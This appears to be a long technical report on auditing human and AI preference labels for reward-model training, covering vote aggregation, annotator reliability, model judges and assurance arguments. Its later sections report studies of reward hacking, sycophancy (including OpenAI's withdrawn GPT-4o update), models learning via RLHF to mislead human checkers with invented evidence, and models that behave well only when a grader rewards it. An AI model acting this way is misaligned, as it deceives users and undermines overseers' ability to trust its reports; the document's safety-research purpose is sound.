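With enough data and all pairs compared equally often, standard reward-model training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers. Suppose the user with the frail father could also receive answer C, which advises her to give up her job. The 60 annotators who prefer A rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so it averages 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent against A and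 100 per cent against C, so it averages 70 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A to B. If C were not in the data, the model would score A highest.

This also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. A retest wouldn't detect the lie if they repeated it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by training a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. From this they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. They tested one version on Anthropic's early preference data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A checker can treat a low r² as a sign that the file is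 missing information, but can't tell from it what is missing. Here, it was a column recording which question each annotator had answered.

Forcing people to choose one answer can also hide that they would accept several, and training only on the chosen answer would discard the others. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts, many of which were about religion, language or politics. For 79 per cent of prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer.

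That percentage is weaker evidence of shared cultural views than it seems. The participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had more than one majority-accepted answer. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, some accepted an answer about the use of Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

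### What a checker can still verify

A checker can start with whom the annotators are supposed to represent and how the developer recruited them. PRISM is a good example. Kirk and colleagues recruited UK and US samples, which *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, describes as 300 people each, matched to quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. They ran 33 separate studies for other countries so that those with the most active workforces wouldn't dominate. They also state that the UK and US samples still differed somewhat from census data, and that the whole dataset leans towards white, Western, educated English speakers.

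The record should cover both the people the developer selected and those who remain in the final data. Chua and colleagues chose 44 participants to cover Malaysia's main ethnic groups and a range of ages, but only 20 remained after task completion and quality filtering, and some age bands had only one person.

The choice of annotators can determine which model looks best. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each picked a favourite model from PRISM, then measured how well it suited other people. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white participants in the US data chose models that suited the whole population at least as well but non-white participants less well. An auditor who looked only at the average would have missed this difference. Even the most popular model had at most a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite of the four on screen, so no choice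 pleased everyone.

A panel that matches the census may not have the same mix of values as the population. In PluriHarms, annotators' measured traits, such as education, politics and moral outlook, explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in harm ratings, or 7 per cent when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits. Much of the variation came from the prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. A developer can therefore prove that its panel matches a population on age and ethnicity, but has to argue separately that the panel represents that population's views.

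The annotation file should keep every individual label, along with the annotator's code, the time and the guideline version. If it contains only the majority label for each item, nobody can calculate test-retest consistency or see whether the same minority was always outvoted. Detailed profiles can make annotators identifiable, so a developer may have to let auditors inspect the profiles under controlled conditions instead of publishing them.

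Repeated items are inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to find someone who answers at random but not to measure consistency precisely. With 20 repeats, a consistency score of 68 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Pooling everyone's repeats gives a much more precise estimate for the project as a whole.

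### Choosing a rule for combining votes

Finally, the developer has to state how it combines the labels. Suppose the 100 annotators also rate the three answers to the woman with the frail father. The 60 give A, B and C scores of 100, 50 and 40, and the other 40 give them 40, 50 and 45. Four reasonable rules produce two different winners:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | 60 | 40 | 0 | A |
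| Highest average rating | 76 | 50 | 42 | A |
| Highest average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% | B |
| Highest rating from the less satisfied group | 40 | 50 | 40 | B |

An auditor with the individual labels can recompute every row and confirm that the developer applied the rule it announced. The auditor can also check whether the developer chose the rule before seeing the results, and count how many winners would change under another rule. But the auditor can't determine from the labels whether the enthusiasm of 60 people should outweigh the objections of 40. Conitzer and colleagues, whose 2024 work Chua and colleagues cite, treat this as a normative choice.

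Developers make the same kind of choice when they remove annotators. In PluriHarms, dropping the people whom Ghafouri and colleagues classed as inconsistent would make the harm ratings stricter. Developers might record this in a quality-control log as removing noise, but it also changes whose judgment counts. They could avoid the vote with a prescriptive guideline that specifies which answer annotators should prefer, but then whoever wrote the guideline has made the choice for the annotators.

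A developer who relies on standard reward-model training has also chosen a rule, even if no one discussed it. The record should therefore state the rule, who approved it, their reasons and which groups do worse under it. An auditor can then check that the entry is complete and accurate, and people who disagree with the choice know what to challenge.

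## What changes when AI models help to produce the labels?

Annotation records usually name a person for each label, but when AI models help to produce the labels, that person may not have made the judgment. Annotators can use a chatbot without saying so, developers can show them a model's suggestions to review, or a model can produce the labels alone. Most checks are based on the assumption that the named person made the judgment.

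### Undisclosed chatbot use

Estimates of undisclosed AI use come from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers summarise texts, then used a classifier to detect summaries written by a language model. They estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of workers used one, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). In a survey by Zhang and colleagues (2025), 34 per cent of participants on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific said they had used a model for open-ended questions. Some people probably hid their use, so the true figure may be higher.

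A detector of chatbot answers misses some of them and flags some answers written by people. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers come from a chatbot, and a detector catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the human answers. It flags 240 + 70, or 310 answers. The total is close to the true 300, but people wrote 70 of the flagged answers. A detector like this can estimate how much of a dataset is affected, but it is a poor basis for dismissing an annotator.

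Deterrents help only partly. In a later experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues cut estimated model use by about half by asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste.

Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may have missed it. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Only five had used detection software. Twenty-five removed the affected answers, while six kept them without special treatment.

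At least 31 of the 44 researchers who noticed the problem had taken precautions, mostly warnings and attention checks. The survey has no matching figure for researchers who noticed nothing, so this doesn't show that precautions fail. People who worry about the problem were also more likely to respond. Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

Chatbot use is harder to detect in preference data than in written answers. A worker who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on its choice leaves no prose to examine. If many workers consult the same chatbot and it favours longer answers, their labels will share a systematic error that collecting more labels won't correct.

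### Annotators who review a model's suggestions

Many developers openly let a model suggest labels and have people confirm or correct them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this on a subjective task. Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccination and marked which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

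A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, one as plain text, one as text marked as coming from AI, and one already highlighted on the screen. In total, 410 people took part, including those in repeats with another model and another set of conversations.

| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
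| Share that all five annotators also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority labels (1 = perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts with the theme "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so its score rose only because the human labels had become more like them. An auditor who saw a score of 0.79 would think the model was fairly accurate, and the record would correctly show that five people had reviewed every excerpt. The suggestions didn't save time either, though part of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful they were. Annotators reported more confidence in their answers.

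Schroeder and colleagues can't show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse, because their task had no agreed right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value "according to the AI", and asked whether the value was correct. They had written the suggested values themselves so that they could control the errors.

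Participants judged ten tables, of which the last seven counted. They were right about 67 per cent of the time. As four of the seven suggestions were wrong, someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57 per cent. How often people noticed an error depended on its type:

- 82 per cent noticed a misspelt number;
- about 77 per cent noticed a value from the wrong year or emissions category;
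- 31 per cent noticed a value that broke the definitions in the instructions.

Human review is therefore weakest against a model that misreads the guideline, which is also the error most likely to repeat across a dataset.

Participants rejected fewer AI suggestions when they had to enter the correct value for each one they rejected. Accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, because the sceptics missed fewer errors. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

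### Why shared suggestions raise agreement

Suppose annotators choose between two answers and each is right 75 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. Two of them agree on 62.5 per cent of items. Now they all see the same suggestion, which is also right 75 per cent of the time. Each annotator accepts it without thinking on 80 per cent of items and judges independently on the rest.

| | Independent annotators | Same suggestion shown to all |
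|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one annotator | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 62.5% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 84% | 76% |

Agreement rises by 24 percentage points, although nobody's labels are more accurate. Three labels now provide little more information than one, because most of them are copies of the same suggestion. Agreement in such a project therefore isn't evidence of reliability, and a majority vote no longer removes much error.

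The remedy is to record the annotator's own judgment before showing the model's answer. The annotator may then change the label, and the file keeps both versions. A team can use the first judgments to measure agreement and test the model, and the final ones for training. This loses most of the time the model was meant to save, so the team might do it only for a random sample of items.

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe how annotators at Duolingo, the language-learning company, labelled what short sentences reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. The annotators made their judgments before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed random samples and selected cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues don't measure how much anchoring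 this procedure prevented. GPT-4o had also helped to develop the guideline by summarising patterns in earlier labels, so a model may have influenced the annotators before they saw any items.

### From a written principle to a preference label

In AI feedback, a model takes the annotator's place. Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a model judged which answers were less harmful while people still judged helpfulness. For the question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, it works roughly like this:

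1. The developer writes a principle, such as "Choose the answer less likely to lead to physical harm." It should trace back to a requirement, for instance in a behaviour specification.
2. Software puts the principle, the question and both answers into a prompt that tells the judge model to reply "A" or "B".
3. The software reads off the probability of each reply. If "A" has 0.60 and "B" has 0.15, it rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.80 and 0.20.
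4. It swaps the answers and repeats the process, because judge models often favour a position. If the same answer now gets 0.60, the average is 0.70.
5. The file stores 0.70 as the preference label, and the reward model learns to reproduce it.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.70 gives a score gap of ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, whether it means that 70 of 100 annotators chose the answer or that one model was 70% confident in it. Developers can also adjust a model's probabilities. When Anthropic's judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.40 and 0.60. Someone who read those labels without knowing about the limit would think the judge had been unsure about every comparison.

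### Testing a model judge against people

Annotators disagree with each other, so a developer can't expect a model to agree with all of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes checking whether the model represents the group at least as well as individual annotators do. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three people and a model each choose between two answers to each of 100 prompts. For each prompt, the test counts how many of the other two annotators agree with the model and how many agree with annotator 1. The model and annotator 1 make the same choice on 80 prompts, which are ties. On the remaining 20, the other two annotators both side with the model 12 times, both side with annotator 1 five times, and split three times, which are also ties. Because ties count for both sides, the model is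 at least as good as annotator 1 on 95 prompts, and annotator 1 is at least as good as the model on 88.

The model beats annotator *j* if a significance test supports:

ρ_model > ρ_j − ε

The two shares here are 0.95 and 0.88. The term ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The test repeats the comparison, setting aside each of the other annotators in turn, and corrects for running several comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six models passed with at least one type of prompt.

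Preference data often doesn't fit this design, because hundreds of people label a few items each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) therefore compare panels in *AltRA-Test*. Their software repeatedly draws a random set of items with several human labels each and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one human label per item with the model's and recalculates. By default, the model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) very probably rises by less than a tenth. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.40, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.34.

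Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed the test, or 35 per cent. With the best of five prompting techniques for each model, 47 per cent passed. Some of that gain may come from picking the best of five results, so a developer should fix the prompt before running the test. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that level the annotators have little in common for a model to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass while failing to represent a smaller group, and suggest testing each group separately.

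Neither test detects a mistake that most annotators share. Suppose a pharmacist correctly rejects the reassuring answers about drug combinations, while two laypeople and the model always choose them. When the test by Calderon and colleagues sets the pharmacist aside, the two laypeople agree with the model, so it wins every item. When the test sets a layperson aside, the model ties on every item, which counts as a win over that person if ε is above zero. The model therefore beats all three people despite being wrong on every item. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that compares the model with a single expert, which would suit this case better.

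In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that agreement with people can't validate a model judge if the human judgments aren't valid themselves. Sometimes the model and the annotators also have different tasks. Annotators for SummEval, a popular test of text summaries, rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies had models rate one summary at a time or compare two, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One of three studies gave the model no definition of fluency, and another used its own.

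### Judging research proposals

A task can also be so hard that human experts show little agreement against which to test a model. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

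To get usable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other researchers would match the labels 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models, matching 60 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general tests of AI agents, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge.

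Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. The human figure is also an estimate, because it is often based on one person's score for the first proposal and another person's for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but its overall score of 60 per cent implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up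 to 25 points.

A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little computation and had no web search. The ten-minute figure is correct, since the researchers had 150 minutes to discuss and judge 15 proposals. The result also concerns agreement with experts' opinions, which isn't the same as research ability. *TasteVal* (2026) instead compares AI systems with human experts at designing and interpreting experiments, and its experts first spent 4 to 16 hours studying the field.

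### Treating the labelling model as a tool

Engineers already have a procedure for software they rely on but can't fully check. A compiler, for example, turns source code into the program that runs in a car, so a faulty compiler can put the same error into every car that runs the program. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require engineers to work out what an error in such a tool could cause, and ISO 26262 also requires them to judge whether someone would notice the error.

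IEC 61508 has three classes for tools used during development. Nobody wrote them for labelling models, but they carry over fairly easily:

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Ordinary example | Labelling example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot affect the finished software | Text editor | Model that drafts emails to annotators |
| T2 | Can hide a fault but not create one | Test program | Model that flags suspicious labels for a person to check |
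| T3 | Can put a fault into the finished software, directly or indirectly | Compiler | Model that writes preference labels |

T3 is a safer choice than T2 for a model that suggests labels, even though a person makes the decision, because majorities of annotators adopted more than 80 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions in the New York experiment. For T3 tools, IEC requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or, if that evidence is not available, measures to control the effects of the tool's faults.

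Under ISO 26262, a team first determines whether a tool's malfunction could introduce an error or leave one undetected. If it could, the team rates its confidence in preventing or detecting the error as high, medium or low. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1, which requires no further qualification. Medium gives level 2 and low gives level 3.

Suppose a labelling model prefers reassuring answers about drug combinations. The error would pass into the reward model, so the answer to the first question is yes. If the team inspects 300 random labels and 0.5 per cent of the pairs concern drug combinations, the sample contains one or two such pairs on average, and none 22 per cent of the time. An inspector without medical training might not recognise the error anyway. Confidence is low, so the model is at level 3.

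The team could improve the rating by having a pharmacist label 300 drug-combination pairs before seeing the model's choices. This would justify more confidence only about errors on drug combinations. The team would still have to consider other errors, such as the model favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first.

At levels 2 and 3, ISO 26262 lets a team qualify a tool through experience from earlier use, an evaluation of how the tool was developed, validation, or development to a safety standard. A team that rents a commercial model can rarely inspect its development. Experience with an earlier version is weak evidence because a new version may judge the same answers differently. The team therefore has to validate the model, using tests like those above.

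When a team validates a model as an annotator, the result applies only to the configuration that the team tested. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 older models on labeling hate speech in Bangla. Rewording the instructions could change the labels, and so could changing only the identity assigned to the model, such as from "Male" to "Female". A team that edits its prompt should therefore repeat the validation, just as it would after switching models.

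### When the checker shares the labeller's mistakes

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Two pumps don't protect a plant from a power cut if both run on the same supply. Labelling has the same problem when the model that labels, the model that checks and the model in training share an origin, such as a developer, base model or training data.

Suppose a labelling model mislabels 5,000 of 50,000 pairs, and a checking model misses 10 per cent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, 500 wrong labels remain. If the checker has the same flaw that caused 1,500 of the errors, it misses all of those and 10 per cent of the other 3,500, so 1,850 wrong labels remain, nearly four times as many.

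Labels from different companies' models aren't necessarily independent. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Meta's Llama had an average F1 score of 0.44 against the labels of unassisted people, but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The two models may both have labeled some items correctly that people got wrong, but a project that used one model to check the other would have overestimated how well both matched human judgment.

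If the model in training comes from the same family as the AI judge that helped produce its labels, it may already tend to give the same wrong answers, and training on those labels strengthens that tendency. A final test that uses the same judge would count these mistakes as successes. The trained model may also learn to produce whatever answers that judge scores highly. At least one check should therefore come from a different source, such as experts who label without seeing the model's answer, a program that runs the code, or a database of drug interactions.

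### What the file should record

For labels that a model produced or influenced, a checker needs:

- the exact model version, the settings and the dates of use;
- the full prompt, including the principle, the order of the answers and any limits on the probabilities;
- the validation results for that configuration, with the pass mark the team set beforehand;
- the origin of every labelling, checking and trained model;
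- for each label, whether a person made it alone, a person made it after seeing a suggestion, or a model made it alone;
- the suggestion, the human's first judgment if there was one, the final label, and who changed it.

Where annotators may use their own chatbots, Velutharambath and colleagues also suggest recording which tool each annotator used, what they used it for, and how heavily they relied on it.

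These entries let a checker calculate the share of labels that involved a model and the override rate, which is the share of model suggestions that annotators changed. Suppose people made 8,000 of 50,000 labels alone and 30,000 after seeing a suggestion, and a model made the other 12,000. A model was then involved in 84 per cent of the labels, or more if some annotators secretly used chatbots. If annotators changed 2,400 of the 30,000 suggestions, the override rate was 8 per cent, which could mean that the suggestions were good or that nobody looked closely. To find out, experts could label a random sample of the same items without seeing the suggestions. If this showed that 20 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, about 6,000 needed changing, and the annotators corrected at most 40 per cent of those.

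## How far do sound labels support a claim about the trained model?

An annotation file can show that labels are sound, but a safety claim is about what the finished model does. An assurance argument lays out the steps between the two. The example here argues for a modest claim, that the model declines requests in category X as policy requires.

Let X be requests for help buying prescription drugs without a prescription. The policy is to decline these but answer questions about what the drugs do. If a user writes, "I've run out of sertraline and my doctor is away. Which website will sell me some?", the model should refuse to name a seller, but explain the risk of stopping suddenly and suggest asking a pharmacist.

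Nobody can test the claim until it has numbers. The developer might claim that, in English text chats, the model declines at least 99 per cent of requests in X and at most 2 per cent of permitted questions about the same drugs. Without the second number, a model that declined every request would pass.

### The argument in five steps

| Step | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline expresses the policy | A table linking each policy clause to a rule; a test with two separate teams | A clause with no rule; a policy change after labelling |
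| The labels follow the guideline | Expert inspection of a random sample from X; qualification and quality-control records | A mistake that most annotators share; too few items from X |
| The reward model learned the rule | Its accuracy on held-out pairs, both from X and from permitted questions | A shortcut, such as a high score for any apology |
| Training made the language model follow the rule | Tests of the finished model on new prompts | Optimisation that exploits errors in the reward model; another reward that pulls the other way |
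| The deployed model behaves like the tested one | Tests with the product's own instructions, memory and tools; monitoring after release | Requests unlike those in the tests; a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test |

The apology shortcut comes from a real case in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Such a model would rank "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" above a list of websites, so it would do well on held-out pairs from X. It might also give a high score to an answer that apologised and then named a seller. To expose the shortcut, a checker needs pairs in which the answer that apologises is the wrong one.

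As with the driverless train, an assessor can object to a single step, but she will be less sure of the whole argument than of any one step. If she is 95 per cent sure of each of the five steps and her doubts are independent, she is only 77 per cent sure of all five.

Testing the finished model directly shortens the chain, because it doesn't matter how the model came to decline. But the guideline step remains, since someone has to judge whether the model declined as the policy requires in each answer.

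### What annotators reward besides the right answer

Labels can favour the wrong qualities even when quality-control figures look good. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in model answers while another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5. The crowdworkers passed over 97 per cent of attention checks. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 on factual errors to 0.94 on refusals.

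The researchers then instructed the models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own more careful ones. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. More assertive answers also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive.

They also found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and far more than a factual mistake. This makes sense for summaries and product descriptions, which were among the tasks. But if a developer mixes a few thousand labels from X into a large file of general helpfulness labels, most of the labels will push the model away from refusing.

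People also tend to reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

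They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In 95 per cent of cases, it gave a higher score to an answer that endorsed the misconception than to a bare correction. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 per cent of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each endorsing answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

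More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. They compared the preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

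The margins varied more between datasets within particular types of claim. For users' invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Because the datasets differ in their annotators, instructions and prompts, we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences affected the margin. But a developer can measure this bias before training, as the comparison shows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting the data by type of claim.

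### What a reward model learns from the labels

A reward model doesn't reproduce its labels perfectly. Sharma and colleagues report that a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the Anthropic data matched about 72 per cent of the annotators' choices. Some of the mismatches are harmless, since no model could or should predict accidental clicks.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of that noise by using questions with one correct answer among four. The reward model with the highest average score picked the correct answer 97 per cent of the time on safety, 85 per cent on factual accuracy and 66 per cent on precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". The safety score is weaker evidence for a claim about X than it looks. Each safety item contained one refusal and three answers that complied, so a reward model that gave every refusal a high score would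 have done at least as well.

High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good language model. Malik and colleagues found that results could deteriorate significantly when the reward model and the language model came from different model families. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it was only 0.22 to 0.38. A score that also took the reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95 on one benchmark. Held-out accuracy is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for a reward model, but weak evidence that a language model trained with it will be good.

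### When optimisation goes too far

Even small errors in a reward model can do damage if a language model is optimised heavily enough against it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) demonstrated this by replacing human annotators with a large "gold" reward model and treating its scores as the truth. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as better, so every label was correct by definition. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

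They measured optimisation by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score was approximately:

- d(α − βd) when the reward model picked the best of *n* answers;
- d(α − β ln d) under reinforcement learning.

The constant α reflects the benefit of following the proxy, and β reflects how quickly its errors take over. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-*n* formula, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. Whatever the constants, the gain returns to zero at twice the value of d where it peaks.

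Label errors can't explain this result, because the labels had none. More labels helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A common safeguard, penalising the language model for drifting from the original model, worked no better than stopping training early. The researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

This probably happens because training moves the model away from the kind of answers the labels cover. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard RLHF may miss the best model for this reason even with unlimited data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same problem in direct preference training, so omitting the reward model doesn't solve it.

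Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. In simplified form, their upper limit on the gain in true quality is:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln M})

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks lowering true quality. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only 2.3 to ln M. Going from 10,000 to 100 million comparisons would raise the limit by 41 per cent.

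The predicted pattern closely fitted the experiments, although a model again supplied the labels. For an assurance argument, the developer should therefore record the KL divergence alongside the number of labels, and set a limit on the divergence before training. The formula is too simplified to determine that limit on its own.

### Wrong answers that become harder to catch

Training a model can also make people less accurate at judging its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to check it.

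| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

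Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't less careful.

When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The imperfect reward was therefore the main problem. The models had only 7 billion parameters and the time limits were tight, so the effect could be larger or smaller in other settings.

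Human review of a finished model therefore isn't an independent check on the human labels used to train it. Reviewers can check the claim about X more reliably than most claims, because people can usually recognise a refusal. They may still miss an answer that declines in its first sentence and explains how to find a seller in its fourth paragraph.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update had passed all of the company's formal release checks, but it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

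OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

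The update generally did well in evaluations before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update despite the testers' unease.

The usual annotation records would not have revealed the fault. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down follow no guideline and pass no qualification test, and normally nobody else rates the same answer. An audit of the ratings by type of claim, like the one by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, might have shown that users rewarded unwarranted agreement. But each change had looked beneficial on its own, so auditing one change might not have predicted their combined effect.

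A table linking each requirement in OpenAI's Model Spec to a release test would have been more useful. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the table would have shown that requirement with no test beside it. Testing the combined model for sycophancy, with a pass mark set in advance, would probably have revealed the fault itself. This is easier to see in hindsight, but OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

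The company also had no rule for weighing the testers' unease against good test results. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good.

### Models that follow the grader

Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a model may behave well only when it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader used in training rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. If the copies behave differently, the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader.

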